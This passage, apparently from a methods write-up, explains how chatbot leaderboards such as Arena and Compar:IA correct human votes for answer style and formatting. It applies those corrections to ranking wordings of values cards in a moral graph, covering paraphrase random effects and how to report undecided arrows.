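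### Style control in chatbot rankings

Without the term for polish, the vote model is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players or products from paired comparisons. They can add other influences on the result, such as which option a judge saw first. The model is named after a 1952 paper, but *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces the idea back at least to work by Zermelo in 1929.

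In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, adapted Dubois and colleagues' length correction for AI judges so that it could be used on human votes. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

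LMSYS then put the differences on a common scale. A length difference of one standard deviation had a weight of 0.249, enough for the longer answer to win about 56% of otherwise even contests. The other three weights were at most 0.031. After LMSYS corrected for these differences, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the method to automatic evaluation, to estimate what people would prefer if all answers had the same style. *SciArena* (2025) used it for answers about scientific literature. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default on the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, since May 2025.

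Arena has since tested a version that also corrects for emoji and tone, and models with a cheerful style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026 for battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model the user had just been talking to. The code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and researchers could use it for values cards if voters chose directly between them.

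### One wording is not enough

The effect of style is easier to estimate in chatbot rankings than in a moral graph, because a chatbot writes a new answer to every question and its style varies from vote to vote. A values card has the same wording every time, so it is impossible to separate how wise people judge the value to be from how well the card is written.

Suppose 55% of voters choose Curiosity over Discipline, and the Curiosity card is one point more polished. The log-odds of choosing Curiosity are then about 0.2. The two values could be equal and the extra polish could add 0.2, polish could have no effect and curiosity could lead by 0.2, or polish could add 0.5 and discipline could lead by 0.3. More votes on these cards would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same result. Many statistical programs will still report a single answer because they favour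 small estimates when several fit equally well, but that preference is not evidence about curiosity.

Researchers could estimate the effect of polished wording from the whole graph if they assume that wiser values are no more likely to have polished cards. That assumption is false if people who have thought hard about a value also describe it better in the interview, and the model would then attribute some of the effect of wisdom to polish.

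A second wording solves the basic problem. If a plain Curiosity card with the same content gets 50% against the same rival, then one point of polish adds 0.2 and the two values have equal standing. But this relies heavily on one pair of cards, which may differ in ways the polish ratings miss. With a full paraphrase set for each value, researchers can add a random effect for each wording:

log-odds of choosing A = (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>A*i*</sub>) − (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *u*<sub>B*j*</sub>) + *w*(*x*<sub>A*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>B*j*</sub>).

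Here a voter sees wording *i* of A and wording *j* of B. The term *u*<sub>A*i*</sub> is whatever makes wording *i* more or less successful than its polish rating predicts. The model assumes that these terms average zero and estimates how much they vary. If a wording does extremely well in only a few votes, the model treats most of its success as luck.

The main benefit is a more accurate margin of error, which now includes the chance that a value happened to be worded well or badly. As with the multilevel model for polish, researchers should also add a term for how readily each voter says "yes" in general.

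A trial as small as the first one would still give only rough estimates. Four wordings for each of 85 values make 340 cards, so with 1,500 votes each card would appear in about nine. Pooling the votes would give an estimate of the weight of polish, but that estimate would also be uncertain. Huang and colleagues had 795 usable votes in their first round and 1,096 in their second. They estimated the weight of length at 0.17 in the first round (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37) and 0.39 in the second (0.24 to 0.56). The weight of bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Some of these differences could be real, because the chatbots had changed between rounds, but the intervals are wide enough that they could also be due to chance.

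### When the correction removes merit

In the largest recent study of style control, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They corrected for formatting, length and features of the language, such as how varied the vocabulary was. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

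Such large movements don't show that the new ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on people's votes, and the ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the uncorrected one did. The differences were too uncertain to show that the correction did harm, but they gave no sign that it helped. Models that used more formatting also tended to win more votes. Their formatting may have swayed voters, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case the correction removes some of the credit they deserve.

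The same could happen with values cards, because a clear card may reflect a participant's good understanding of the value. Maia Polo and colleagues similarly warn that correcting AI judges for a feature that people also value can make the judges agree with people less.

Researchers can reduce this risk by estimating the weight of polish only from different wordings of the same value, after people who hold that value have confirmed that the content is the same. The estimate then won't rise just because a wise value has clearer cards than other values. The correction also has to avoid adjusting for clarity that changes what someone would do, because that clarity counts as content.

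Even then, the corrected result predicts how people would vote if both cards were equally polished, and such cards may not exist. For example, "Embodied Authenticity" may have no faithful wording as plain as the plainest Discipline card. The prediction would then depend on the formula holding where nobody has tested it.

It can also be hard to separate the effects of individual features. When Zilinskas and colleagues looked at bold text alone on Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. The estimate fell to 19% once they included other formatting, and to 11% in a slightly smaller sample once they also included length and language. On values cards, number of items, length and detail would probably be correlated too, so researchers may be able to estimate a card's combined advantage much better than the contribution of each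 feature.

### What the correction misses

The correction can adjust only for measured features, and Arena's first version left out tone. The random effects help with unmeasured features only if those features vary between wordings of the same value. If every writer finds kindness easier to describe warmly than obedience, the model's estimate of kindness's standing will include the effect of that warmth.

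A single weight may also not fit every situation. In 2025, Arena stopped correcting its ranking of search tools for style by default because style affected those votes differently. On Compar:IA, after accounting for other features, bold text raised the odds of winning by about 16% when people voted after one question but only 3% when they had asked several. People chose how long to continue, so longer conversations may not have caused the difference. Still, a weight estimated from votes on homework might not apply to abortion, where many voters have firmer views. Researchers should estimate separate weights for the three questions if they have enough votes, or at least check whether a single weight predicts the votes on each question equally well.

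Randomising the presentation would give better evidence than any of these corrections. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both recommend such experiments for chatbots. For values cards, the experiment is to assign wordings at random, and the statistical model then combines the results across the graph.

### Two rankings and undecided arrows

Since neither ranking is clearly the right one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the original and corrected rankings, and choosing the corrections before seeing the results. Otherwise, researchers could keep trying corrections until they get a ranking they like. For a moral graph, the comparison should begin with the arrows, because people voted on those.

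The table does this for the small graph above, using invented results. The Curiosity card has a polish advantage of 0.2 over each of the other cards. Each share is for the second value named.

| Move | Original share | Corrected share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline to Curiosity | 53% | 48% | Undecided |
| Discipline to Steady Habits | 71% | 71% | Keep the arrow |
| Curiosity to Following Passions | 64% | 68% | Keep the arrow |

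The correction changes the direction of the first arrow, but reversing the arrow would put too much trust in the correction, so researchers should mark it as undecided. They can then run PageRank with the arrow in each direction and without it. "Following Passions" and "Steady Habits" both score between 24% and 36%, and each can come first or second, so the report should list them as joint winners.

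Arena similarly reports, beside each chatbot's rank, the best and worst rank it could have if the true scores lay anywhere within their margins of error. Two chatbots whose ranges overlap count as tied. But margins of error based only on the votes don't include the effect of wording. In their second round, Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their own votes, and Nvidia's version of the chatbot beat the runner-up in 99.5% of them. Once they corrected for style, it no longer had a clear lead. For values cards, researchers should therefore draw new samples of wordings as well as votes, and report how often each value comes first.

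The number of undecided arrows may be small. On Compar:IA, correcting for formatting alone moved some models by more than 20 places but changed the expected winner in only 5.3% of comparisons. Rankings can move that much because many models have similar scores, so a small change in score moves a model past several others. A list of undecided arrows would show readers what the correction changed better than a list of movements in rank.

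Chance leaves many more arrows in doubt. An arrow with 15 votes needs at least 12 on one side to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A strict rule would mark every arrow below that as undecided, which might remove much of a graph as small as the first one. It seems better to label arrows that change direction after correction separately from arrows that need more votes, since more votes on the same cards would help only the second kind.

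In the case study, the team left conflicts out of the moral graph when it could not resolve them, about 4% of the time, so that a chatbot could use its own discretion. An undecided arrow between discipline and curiosity would also let the chatbot suggest a fixed time for homework or begin with what the boy is building on his computer, depending on what the parent had already tried.
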